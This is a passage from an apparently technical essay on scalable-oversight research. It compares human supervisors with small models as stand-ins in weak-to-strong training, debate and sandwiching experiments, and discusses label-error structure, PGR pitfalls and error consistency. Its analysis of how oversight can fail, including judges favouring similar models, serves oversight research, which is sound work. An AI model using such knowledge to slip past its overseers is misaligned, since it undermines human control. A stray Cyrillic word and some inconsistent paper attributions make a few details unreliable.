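weight = 2 × (σ(gap) − 0.5), where σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

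A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, so the student learns nothing from that pair. A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a very large gap gives a weight near 1. The labeller learned from 30% of the human labels and then labelled the remaining 70% of the pairs for the student.

The main results cover two model families, three datasets and three training algorithms. The "human" labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, actually came from GPT-4, which leaves twelve comparisons with human labels. Each student's score was how often a reward model rated its reply above one from a student that had only had the imitation stage. Students trained on weighted labels outscored students trained on human labels in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by 3.4 points on average. Tao and Li's original method, which has no weights, won six and lost six, and averaged 0.4 points below human labels.

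Weighting may be useful in training, but it doesn't fix the comparison's problems. The small model still learned from human labels, the starting model still depended on the label source, and the scorers were again reward models and GPT-4. Weighting also adds a mismatch, because only the model's labels had weights. A fairer test would weight the human labels too, for example by how many workers agreed on a pair.

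Another problem is that each student seems, from the description, to have been scored against its own starting model. If so, human labels that produced a better starting model would have made the later improvement look smaller. When Afzali and colleagues compare students of different sizes, they point out that a stronger baseline leaves less room to improve.

The results are also less stable than the averages suggest, and most come from single training runs. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student trained on human labels for HH-RLHF scores 71.5% in one of the paper's comparisons and 64.4% in another. The same model trained on weighted labels scores 69.9%, between those two scores.

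When Afzali and colleagues rebuilt Tao and Li's labeller, its choices matched human labels on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a 13-billion-parameter student trained with this method scored 56.7%, compared with 56.9% for one trained on human labels. Either the labels contained useful information that had little to do with the crowd workers' preferences, or the score depends only weakly on label quality. Neither explanation would justify substituting the small model for people.

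Other tests in the paper show how much the labeller depends on its human training data. When 80% of that data concerned harmlessness and only 20% helpfulness, the student's helpfulness score was 3.1 points lower with weighting, and 4.1 points lower without it, than with an even mixture. The labeller also did badly when it judged replies that the student wrote during training. On HH-RLHF, the student then scored 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model of about the same size judged the replies. People didn't label those replies, so we don't know whether their judgements would have worked better.

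Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs could have a drawback that average scores don't show. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues studied cases in which a strong student is confidently wrong about examples that its weak teacher is unsure about. Confidence weighting gives the student the least guidance on these examples.

### Human and synthetic errors in image labels

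An older experiment on image classification has human errors and an answer key, which the preference studies lack. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. The dataset's official labels were the answer key.

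The researchers then made synthetic labels that confused the classes at the same rates as people did. If people labelled 5% of trucks as automobiles, the synthetic set also had 5% of trucks labelled as automobiles. But people tend to mislabel the trucks that look like automobiles, while the synthetic errors fell on trucks at random. The team trained the same kind of image classifier on each set of labels and tested it on correctly labelled images. The table shows the results with standard training, which makes no allowance for wrong labels. The synthetic figures are the human figures plus the published differences.

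| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy after human errors | Accuracy after synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

When one worker labeled each image, human errors lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7.9 points. Synthetic errors lowered it by only 1.9 points, although the share of wrong labels and the classes confused were the same. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, which makes their mistakes easier for a network to learn.

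The kind of error also changed which training methods beat standard training. On the worst set of labels, Co-teaching+, in which two networks pick out probably correct examples for each other, beat standard training by 5.6 points when the errors were human but fell 0.8 points behind when they were synthetic. CAL, another method for handling wrong labels, gained 7.7 points with human errors and lost 0.9 with synthetic ones. A researcher who tested only on synthetic errors would have rejected both methods, so even the weakest version of the proxy claim, that methods rank in the same order, would have failed here. Divide-Mix, one of the two most accurate methods on the human version of these labels, was about 93% accurate with either kind of error.

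The size of the effect depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 40.2% of the human labels were wrong, but standard training did only 1.2 points worse with human errors than with synthetic ones. Several other methods did slightly better with the human errors.

Random errors were the less harmful kind in the image experiment but the more harmful kind in Tao and Li's control. The difference may come from how the students were scored. In the image experiment, every misclassified image counts as a full error, so a classifier that learns people's confusions loses accuracy on all similar images. In the preference experiment, the small model mostly disagreed with people about replies of similar quality, where the choice made little difference to the reward. If scoring does explain the difference, the way researchers score the student can affect which of two supervisors with equal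 error rates is the worse teacher.

Wei and colleagues compared people's labels with labels containing random errors, not with a small model's labels. Like people, a small model may make most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, which would make it a better stand-in for them than random errors are. The experiment shows only that a substitute can match people's error rate and still give the wrong answer.

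### The experiment that is still missing

Several other lines of work resemble the missing comparison but lack one of its parts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model, usually a large and capable one, replaces the people who compare replies in RLHF. Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of the two methods. Tao and Li describe it as finding that a strong model's labels worked nearly as well as human ones, while Afzali and colleagues write that RLAIF often did better. Either result would be about whether a strong model can replace people, but the proxy claim is about a weak model.

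*Trust Functions* uses weak teachers and tasks with correct answers. The researchers train a separate network on a small set of checked examples to predict which of the teacher's labels are reliable, then train the student only on those. In world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, these students matched and sometimes exceeded students trained on correct answers. The comparison did not include students trained on human labels.

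The study closest in design to the hypothetical one involved no people. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters to judge whether answers to science exam questions were correct. It did this under three conditions: alone, with background information from a model with 7 billion parameters, and after a debate between two copies of that larger model. They then trained a separate copy of the larger model on each set of labels. They call the second condition "human-AI interaction", with the small model in the role of the human.

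| Help for the small model | Accuracy of its labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Three-round debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background information improved the labels by 7.3 points but the student by only 2.2. A method's effect on a supervisor's answers can therefore be much larger than its effect on the student. Debate left both figures almost unchanged. Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters followed instructions poorly and that the small judge struggled with the longer text. People might have coped better, but the experiment can't show that.

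| Study | Human labels | Small model's labels | Independent answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li | Yes | Yes, learned from people's labels in the same dataset | No |
| Afzali and colleagues | Yes, except in UltraFeedback | Yes, learned from labels in the same dataset | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | No, synthetic errors instead | Yes |
| Sang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

A limited search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that collected new labels from non-experts and a small model on the same questions, scored both sets of labels against an independent key, and trained a student on each set. The search may have missed one.

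The training version of the hypothetical study could fill this gap if the small model never learns from the recruits' answers and the researchers test the students on new questions with checked answers. The researchers could then see whether debate improves the students equally under human and model supervision.

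## What must be the same for both kinds of supervisor?

Getting from a question to a trained student takes several steps. If people and the small model go through one of them differently, their results may differ for that reason rather than because one supervisor is human. The table lists the steps in order, with the error that a mismatch at each step causes.

| Step | What to keep the same | Error if it differs |
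|---|---|---|
| Questions | The same questions under each method | Harder questions look like poorer supervision |
| Transcripts | The same debates, with the sides in the same order | Better debates look like better judging |
| Instructions | The same task, background facts and warnings | The two sides may be doing different tasks |
| Answer format | The same options, seen together or one at a time | Guessing earns one side a higher score |
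| Confidence scale | The same range and steps | One side looks overconfident because of its scale |
| Labels per question | The same number of independent answers | Pooled judgement looks like individual skill |
| Filtering | The same rule, leaving the same questions | The students learn from different questions |
| Student | The same pretrained model | A better student flatters its supervisor |
| Training recipe | The same algorithm, number of labels and stopping rule | One student has more time to learn its supervisor's errors |
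| Tuning budget | The same number of settings, tried on both kinds of label | The method suits only the labels that researchers tuned it on |

### From question to label

The answer format must be the same for both kinds of supervisor because it sets the score for guessing. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into separate yes-or-no items, each with one candidate answer, and balanced them so that a guesser would score 50%. People who saw the same question with four options would score 25% by guessing, and they could also compare the options, which the model could not. In the hypothetical study, both kinds of supervisor see the same two answers together and choose one.

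The order of the answers should also be set by the same rule for both kinds of supervisor. Khan and colleagues had model judges read each debate twice, with the sides swapped, because the models tended to favour one position. People judged each debate once, in a random order. The two procedures give much the same average accuracy, but they may not give equally good training labels. The student needs one label per question, and a label that combines two readings may be better than one from a single reading. Drawing one random order per question and using it for every supervisor avoids the problem.

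People in that study rated their confidence from 5% to 95%. The researchers calculated GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, which can come very close to 100%. The different scales could explain some of the contrast between underconfident people and an overconfident model, since someone who is right 98% of the time when certain will look underconfident if the scale stops at 95%. Capping the model's confidence at 95% before comparing would remove this part of the contrast.

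A student trained on probabilities can also get more information than one trained on single choices. On the language benchmarks in the OpenAI experiments, the supervisors' labels were probabilities, which distinguished near-guesses from confident answers. A човек's single choice doesn't include that information. To make the labels comparable, researchers can reduce the model's probabilities to single choices, or ask people how confident they are and include that in their labels.

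The number of labels per question can matter even more. If people are right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five people is right about 72% of the time. Five answers from the same small model will mostly repeat its mistakes. A study that compared a five-person vote with one model answer would wrongly attribute ten percentage points of accuracy to the people rather than to the voting.

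Filtering the labels can help one supervisor's student but not the other's. Burns and colleagues trained students on just the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. In the hypothetical study, people are right 78% of the time after the debate and the small model 60%, so the same filter might help only the model's student. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the OpenAI experiments with open models, removed the 10% of labels that a simple classifier most disagreed with, and its students generally did worse than students trained on all the labels. It is therefore safest to use every label in the main comparison. Researchers who want to study a filter can test it as a separate method on both supervisors' labels.

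### Fixed transcripts and live sessions

Because every judge in the hypothetical study reads the same static transcripts, differences in accuracy come from how they read and decide. In interactive sessions, each judge's questions produce a different transcript. If the human judges score higher than the models, they may have weighed the arguments better or drawn out better arguments, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

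Researchers can separate these skills by varying who asks the questions and who decides. One person questions the debaters, then a different person and the small model each read the finished transcript and choose an answer. The researchers repeat this with sessions where the small model asks the questions. If people are right 80% of the time on transcripts with human questions and 76% on those with model questions, human questions raise human readers' accuracy by four percentage points over model questions. The same subtraction on the small model's accuracy shows how much human questions help it. The human reader should not be the person who asked the questions, because that person has had their own doubts answered.

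Khan and colleagues used parts of this design in their static consultancies and when they had GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts that included people's questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy better on interactive debates than on static ones. They think this is probably because it could read the questions.

Static transcripts test only part of a supervisor's job because they don't test how well the supervisor asks questions. This probably mattered little for the questions about a hidden story, since people were equally accurate in static and interactive debates.

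A fixed text can still favour one judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. When two copies of one model debate, this bias should favour neither side. In a consultancy, it could make a small judge model too ready to believe a consultant from the same model family, which would exaggerate debate's advantage over consultancy. Using a small judge model from a different family reduces this risk.

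### From labels to student

A student learns its supervisor's errors as training goes on, so the result depends on when training stops. On language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that using correct answers to choose the stopping point gave a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end, and 0.10 higher than using the supervisor's own labels to choose it. A researcher who used correct answers to choose the stopping point for only one student could create a difference of that size between two equally good supervisors.

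Both students should therefore stop by the same rule, applied to labels from their own supervisor. This requires extra labels. EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts:

1. questions with correct labels, to train the weak supervisor
2. questions with the supervisor's labels, to train the student
3. questions with the supervisor's labels, to decide when to stop
4. questions with correct labels, to test all the models

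In a matched experiment, people have to label the second and third parts. They also have to answer the test questions if the researchers want to calculate PGR, which compares supervisor and student on the same questions. Questions about the same passage should stay in the same part, as they did in the OpenAI experiments, so that a supervisor doesn't train on a passage and then label questions about it.

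The choice of score can introduce another mismatch. EleutherAI calculated PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. ROC AUC requires graded scores, which a person who only picks an answer doesn't provide, while accuracy works for both kinds of supervisor.

Tuning is probably where a team will be most tempted to treat the two supervisors differently, because model labels are cheap. A team could try dozens of training settings on the small model's labels, then apply the winner once to the human labels. Those settings would suit the small model's errors and give its student an unfair advantage. The team should try the same list of settings on both kinds of label, using questions outside the main study. Several datasets would be better than one, since EleutherAI's results varied strongly between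 datasets. In its tests, adding a training term that rewards confident predictions beat standard training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average benefit was not statistically clear.

### When equal treatment is unfair

Identical conditions can suit one kind of supervisor better than the other. Khan and colleagues gave people and models the same kind of debate, but its format was closer to what people wanted than to what worked for models. Model judges were more accurate when debaters presented only quotations than when they also made arguments, which the debater with the wrong answer could use to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments because they were more natural for people to read. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. The researchers used three rounds, partly to leave room for two human questions. In a survey,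 7 of the 16 human judges who replied said that more than three rounds would be useful.

It is also difficult to give both kinds of supervisor the same instructions. People may need a short page and some practice, while a model may need an exact output format and room to reason before it answers. Khan and colleagues found that some prompt changes that worked for Claude models didn't carry over to GPT models, so there is even less reason to expect one prompt to suit both a model and a person.

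One remedy is to give human and model supervisors the same wording, format and number of attempts. This estimates how they differ under one set of conditions. Other researchers can repeat the study exactly, but a new prompt might give a different result, and the original prompt may have happened to suit one side.

The other remedy is to compare each side's best version. Researchers develop one set of instructions for people and another for the model, using questions outside the main study, then compare how the two sides perform with the best instructions found for each. This estimates how people and the model differ after a competent team has prepared both. It is closer to practice, since researchers usually adjust their prompts and companies usually train their raters. But the result depends on how much effort went into preparing each side.

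The effort spent on preparing human and model supervisors has no common unit. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks and 2,362 human judgements on trials before their main experiment. A model could produce that many judgements far faster and more cheaply, so equal time or equal money would allow it many more trials. A workable rule for the hypothetical study is to test five versions of the instructions for each kind of supervisor on the same 50 development questions, then keep the most accurate version for each.

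Human and model supervisors should also have equal access to correct answers during development. Khan and colleagues deliberately screened their human judges without using the correct answers. In a separate test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on correct answers, and it became as accurate a judge as Claude 2.1, which had no such training. If only the model learns from correct answers, the experiment can't separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of using a model instead of a human.

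For the proxy claim, the best-version comparison is usually more relevant, because the claim is about whether small-model studies predict what well-prepared people would do. A study can check how much the choice matters by testing some people and the small model with both sets of instructions. The wording hardly matters if people lead by 7 points with their own instructions and by 8 with the model's. But if the lead is 2 points with one set and 15 with the other, no single figure describes the difference between people and the model.

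### Why PGR misleads when supervisors differ in accuracy

Even if every step matches, people and the small model may differ in accuracy, which makes their PGRs hard to compare. The table shows two supervisors that each train a copy of the same student.

| Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 90% | 18 / 30 = 0.6 |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |

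The second student is better but has a lower PGR because its supervisor left a smaller gap to close. A researcher who looked only at PGR would choose the labels that produced the worse student.

A difference in ceilings can cause the same reversal. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues trained two students with the same weak supervisor, which had 56.6% accuracy. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The second reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 0.42 because its ceiling was 74.9%. In a matched experiment the students share a ceiling, so the supervisors' accuracy is the main concern.

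PGR also becomes unstable as the supervisor's accuracy approaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.03 if the supervisor is at 60%, but by 0.2 if it is at 85%. Publishing all three accuracies lets readers see when this happens.

The supervisor's accuracy still affects PGR, even though PGR divides by the size of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and PGR rose substantially with larger supervisors. If people and a small model differ in accuracy, their students could have different PGRs for that reason alone.

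One solution is to choose people and a model with the same accuracy, but their accuracy may match under one method and differ under another. For example, both might score 60% unaided, but after a debate the people might score 78% and the model 65%.

Alternatively, researchers can estimate the effect of supervisor accuracy by training students on labels from several model supervisors of different accuracies and plotting each student's accuracy against its supervisor's. Suppose supervisors at 60%, 70% and 80% produce students at 76%, 81% and 85%. If a human supervisor at 70% also produces a student near 81%, the number of errors explains the result. A student at 74% would suggest that people's errors harm the student more than the models' errors do.

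### Which questions the supervisor gets wrong

Burns and colleagues used artificial labels to test the effect of error structure. They recorded a mid-sized model's internal activity as it processed science exam questions, then trained simple classifiers to answer the questions from those recordings. The student could use every feature of the recordings. In the first test, each supervisor could use only some, so the student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. The second test used only random errors, and the third added random errors to the supervisor's own.

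| Errors in the labels | How the researchers made them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A supervisor with fewer features labelled the questions | The student did little better than its supervisor and copied many of its errors |
| Random | They reversed correct labels at random until accuracy matched the supervisor's | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| Both | They added random reversals to labels from a supervisor with 300 features | The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the reversals |

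Random errors did less harm because most labels in any large group of similar questions were still right, so the rule that fitted the group best was the correct one.

The third result also rules out an easy way to match accuracy, which is to reverse some of the more accurate supervisor's labels. Reversing a quarter of the labels from a supervisor who is right 70% of the time would lower their accuracy to 60%. But the student could largely ignore the reversals and learn almost as much as from the original labels, so it would look better than a student whose supervisor was naturally right 60% of the time.

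In another experiment on language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate equal to a small model's and changed only which questions had wrong labels. They reversed labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those the ceiling model was least sure about, or on those it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students quickly learned the errors on long questions. Students trained on the small model's own errors often improved at first and then got worse, while those trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training.

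In an extreme test, the researchers made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with standard training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the added confidence term. A student that could predict people's answers perfectly from the question alone would be in a similar position, so imitation is a serious concern with human labels.

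None of these labels came from people, so the tests show that the structure of errors can matter a great deal, but they don't show whether human errors resemble a small model's.

### Measuring whether two supervisors make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues built on a measure called *error consistency*, which earlier researchers had devised to compare image classifiers with people. It shows how much two supervisors' errors overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

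error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent, which is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) for accuracies a and b.

In the hypothetical study, people are right 62% of the time unaided and the small model is right 55% of the time. The expected overlap is 0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.45, or about 0.51. If the observed overlap is 0.60, error consistency is about 0.18. A score of 0 would mean no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 would mean that people and the model were right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

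People also disagree with one another, so the error consistency between people and the model needs a benchmark. Researchers can use the error consistency between two separate groups of people. Unequal accuracy also limits the score. If one supervisor is 62% accurate and the other 55%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 93% of cases, so their error consistency can't exceed about 0.86.

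Goel and colleagues developed CAPA, a version of error consistency that uses the probabilities models give to their answers and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. With two-choice questions and no probabilities, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency, so the simpler measure is enough here.

They then tested whether the similarity between a supervisor's mistakes and a student's predicts how much the student learns. Four supervisors with one to three billion parameters trained three students with seven to nine billion, on 15 tasks. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes before training were less like the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The accuracy gap accounted for much of the original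 pattern.

Their explanation is that a supervisor can pass on knowledge that the student lacks. Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong. The tasks offered two choices, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

If the explanation is right, the usual ceiling isn't a true limit. On average, supervisors scored 79.2%, their students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46. But at least one of the supervisor and the ceiling model was right on 89.2% of questions, and using that figure as the ceiling lowers PGR to 0.33. Human supervisors who know things the student doesn't could raise the student's score above the usual ceiling, giving a PGR greater than 1.

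This study found only a correlation, and no people took part. If the correlation holds for people, human labels could teach a student better than a small model's labels of equal accuracy, because people's mistakes are probably less like the student's. If the worry about imitation is right, human labels could instead teach the student less well. A matched experiment can test both ideas by measuring each supervisor's error consistency with the untrained student and counting how many of the supervisor's errors the trained student repeats.

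The answer may also change with newer models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. A new small model may therefore err more like the student than its predecessor did, so researchers would need to repeat the test whenever they replace the small model.

### A control with random errors

Researchers can use a third set of labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. They randomly reverse answers in the answer key until the labels are as accurate as people's. In the hypothetical study, they would reverse 38% of answers to match people unaided and 22% to match them after the debate. They then train fresh copies of the same student on these labels with the same recipe, using several random draws because one could be unusually easy or hard to learn from. The earlier image-label experiment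 made a similar comparison for people but had no small model.

The table shows two possible outcomes for a human group and a small model that are both right 62% of the time.

| Source of labels, all 62% correct | Student accuracy, outcome A | Student accuracy, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 82% | 82% |
| People | 74% | 74% |
| Small model | 75% | 81% |

In outcome A, the structure of people's errors lowers the student's score by eight points and the structure of the small model's errors lowers it by seven, so the model reproduces most of the harm. In outcome B, the structure of the model's errors lowers the score by only one point. A researcher who relied on the model would then expect students to overcome human errors far better than they do, even though the two supervisors were equally accurate. If all three students scored about the same, the structure of the errors would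 make little difference on this task.

When the human and model supervisors differ in accuracy, each needs its own control. For example, a small model that is right 55% of the time should be compared with labels that are also 55% correct but have random errors.

Even if people's errors and the model's errors harm the student equally, they could mislead it about different questions. The experiment therefore still needs to measure error consistency and count repeated errors. The control also needs enough labels for its random errors to average out. The students in the OpenAI test of random errors learned from about 13,000 labels. With only a few hundred, the control student could do badly enough to hide the harm done by people's errors.

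## Which people should supervise, and which model should be compared with them?

Human supervisors differ a great deal in skill. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right after 84% of the debates between human debaters. The better half were right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates, about 18 each. Luck explains part of this, because a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, so equally good judges will sometimes have perfect records. Even so, debate between people beat consultancy by only 10 percentage points in that study, so the choice of people could matter as much as the choice of method.

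### Crowd workers, long-term judges and experts outside their field

Crowd workers are the easiest people to recruit, and they resemble the people who rated replies in public datasets such as HH-RLHF. Each usually gives only a few answers, so much of the budget goes on teaching the task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 192 crowd workers £18.16 each for four answers, or about £4.50 an answer, in an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, the extended version of a conference paper. Participants typically spent 29 minutes on the questions and 36 on a tutorial and reasoning tests. The tests did little to identify good supervisors, as even numeracy correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.25). But four answers are a poor measure of one person's accuracy, so the true relationship may be stronger.

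Long-term judges answer many more questions each, which lets researchers study an individual's pattern of errors. They also resemble the trained raters that an AI company might employ. For a second experiment, the same team hired 106 freelancers who had satisfactorily completed a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840, or more than $89,000 in total. Three of the first 70 dropped out, and at least one participant passed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed. A smaller pool would also make the results depend heavily on a few individuals.

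An expert working outside their field, such as a surgeon judging a question about contract law, knows how to weigh technical evidence but doesn't know the answer. Such people best represent a future in which the most capable people available supervise a system that knows more than they do. They are scarce and expensive, and it isn't clear that they would do better. Among the freelancers, medical or legal experience had no detectable effect on how much probability people gave to the correct answers. But that analysis covered all the questions together, so legal experience could have helped with the law questions without having a detectable effect overall.

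These groups may also make different kinds of errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those that come from a difficult question, from a person's stable tendencies, and from passing conditions such as tiredness. A distracted crowd worker may make more errors of the last kind, which should harm a student less because they are close to random. A small model that always gives its most probable answer makes none of these, because it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Asking people some of the questions twice, a few days apart, would show how many of their errors come from passing conditions.

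### Sandwiching

If non-experts supervise, someone else has to check whether they succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement for this called *sandwiching*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts.

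1. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably. They may not use any help from experts, including existing written material.
2. They stop when they believe that the model is doing the task well.
3. Experts check the model's work and compare it with that of a model trained under their own supervision.
4. Researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process.

The goal is a method that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt, because once a system is better than every expert, nobody will be able to check its work the way experts do in these experiments. Cotra, for example, asks whether people with no medical training could get GPT-3 to give only appropriate health advice without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. In a matched experiment, a small model does the same job as the non-experts, and the experts check the results of both.

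Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. Participants could talk to a model with 52 billion parameters but could not retrain it. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. Four people per task answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Questions on a long story, five-minute limit (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
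| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The results exclude one participant per task who scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude such participants, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases in which the model doesn't help. In a matched experiment, researchers should set the cut-off for excluding high scorers in advance and apply it to the small models too.

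### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that skilful questioning had contributed. For the conference paper, also called *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the exam questions, people who ended with the right answer took an average of 4.5 turns, and those who ended with the wrong one took 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people had not asked the model anything. The pattern appeared again in a replication with a stronger model, but not on the story questions.

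The number of turns can't prove this, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows that deference alone could have produced the scores. Suppose people knew some answers and guessed among four options on the others. To score 57.2% alone, they would need to know about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer to the remaining 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6% in total, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

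The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the questions they don't know are no harder for the model. For the story questions, the calculation predicts 72%, below the actual 76.8%. People may have beaten the prediction by asking the model for quotations and checking them against the text.

Deference brings less benefit as models improve. The advantage over the model alone is

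gain = k × (1 − m)

where k is the share of questions that people know and m is the model's accuracy on those questions. If people know 40% of the answers and the model gets 60% of those right, the gain is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. If the model gets 95% of them right, the gain is 2 points, and if it knows everything that people know, there is no gain at all. Someone who follows this strategy never catches an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone, and those are the errors that scalable oversight is supposed to catch.

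Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions that few of them could answer, about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the experiment with crowd workers, each person got four two-choice questions, and GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on three. People were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% after talking to the model, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer. Others first read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%. This group did better when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall.

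Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. But the overall accuracy of 71% implies that people also gave about 100 wrong answers where the model had initially been right, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its initial answer.

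The freelancers in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got the model's suggestions about what to look up. That group scored 73% and the other group scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some wrote that they accepted the answer because they had found nothing to contradict it.

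The freelancers' scores were also unusually similar. If each had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. It was only 4 points in the group without suggestions, which suggests that people were getting the same questions right, probably because they followed the same answers. Ten other people did the research without seeing any model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, showing supervisors the stronger model's answer first may lead a varied group of people to answer much as that model does.

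Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, not debates of several rounds. But their results suggest a baseline for any matched experiment, which is the score a supervisor would get by always accepting the stronger model's preferred answer. In the hypothetical study, the debate should not reveal which answer the stronger model prefers. Researchers can also calculate the method effect separately for questions that unaided supervisors got wrong or were unsure about. A gain on those questions is better evidence that supervisors can use a debate to find answers they don't already know.

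### Ways to pair a model with people

In the hypothetical study, non-experts are right 62% of the time unaided and the small model 55%. Researchers could look for a closer match in several ways, using development questions outside the main 500.

| Pair by | What researchers match | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | The share of questions each gets right without help | Errors on different questions |
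| Accuracy within difficulty bands | The same share, separately for easy, medium and hard questions | Different errors within a band |
| Gap to the student | The distance between each supervisor and its student | Differences between the students |
| Agreement on individual questions | Which questions each gets right or wrong | Differences that appear only after help |

The simplest starting point for choosing comparable people and models is their unaided accuracy, measured on the study's own kind of question rather than on general benchmarks. Carro and colleagues used public leaderboards to check that their debater was stronger than the model judges, but this didn't make those judges comparable with people, who started with far lower accuracy than the models.

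Accuracy after help is a poor basis for choosing which model to compare with people. In one study, people and the small model Qwen2.5-7B both scored close to 58% after debate, but people had become more accurate and Qwen less accurate. Qwen also nearly tied with people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where it was right 70.7% of the time after debate and people were right 70.1% of the time. A researcher who hadn't measured accuracy without help could have taken these near-ties as good evidence that the model can stand in for people.

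To match a model with human recruits of similar accuracy in each difficulty band, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model or the recruits. If they sort questions by the recruits' answers, lucky guesses will make some hard questions look easy. Researchers can have a separate group of people answer the questions first, use their answers to sort the questions into bands, and then check that the model and the recruits have similar accuracy in each band.

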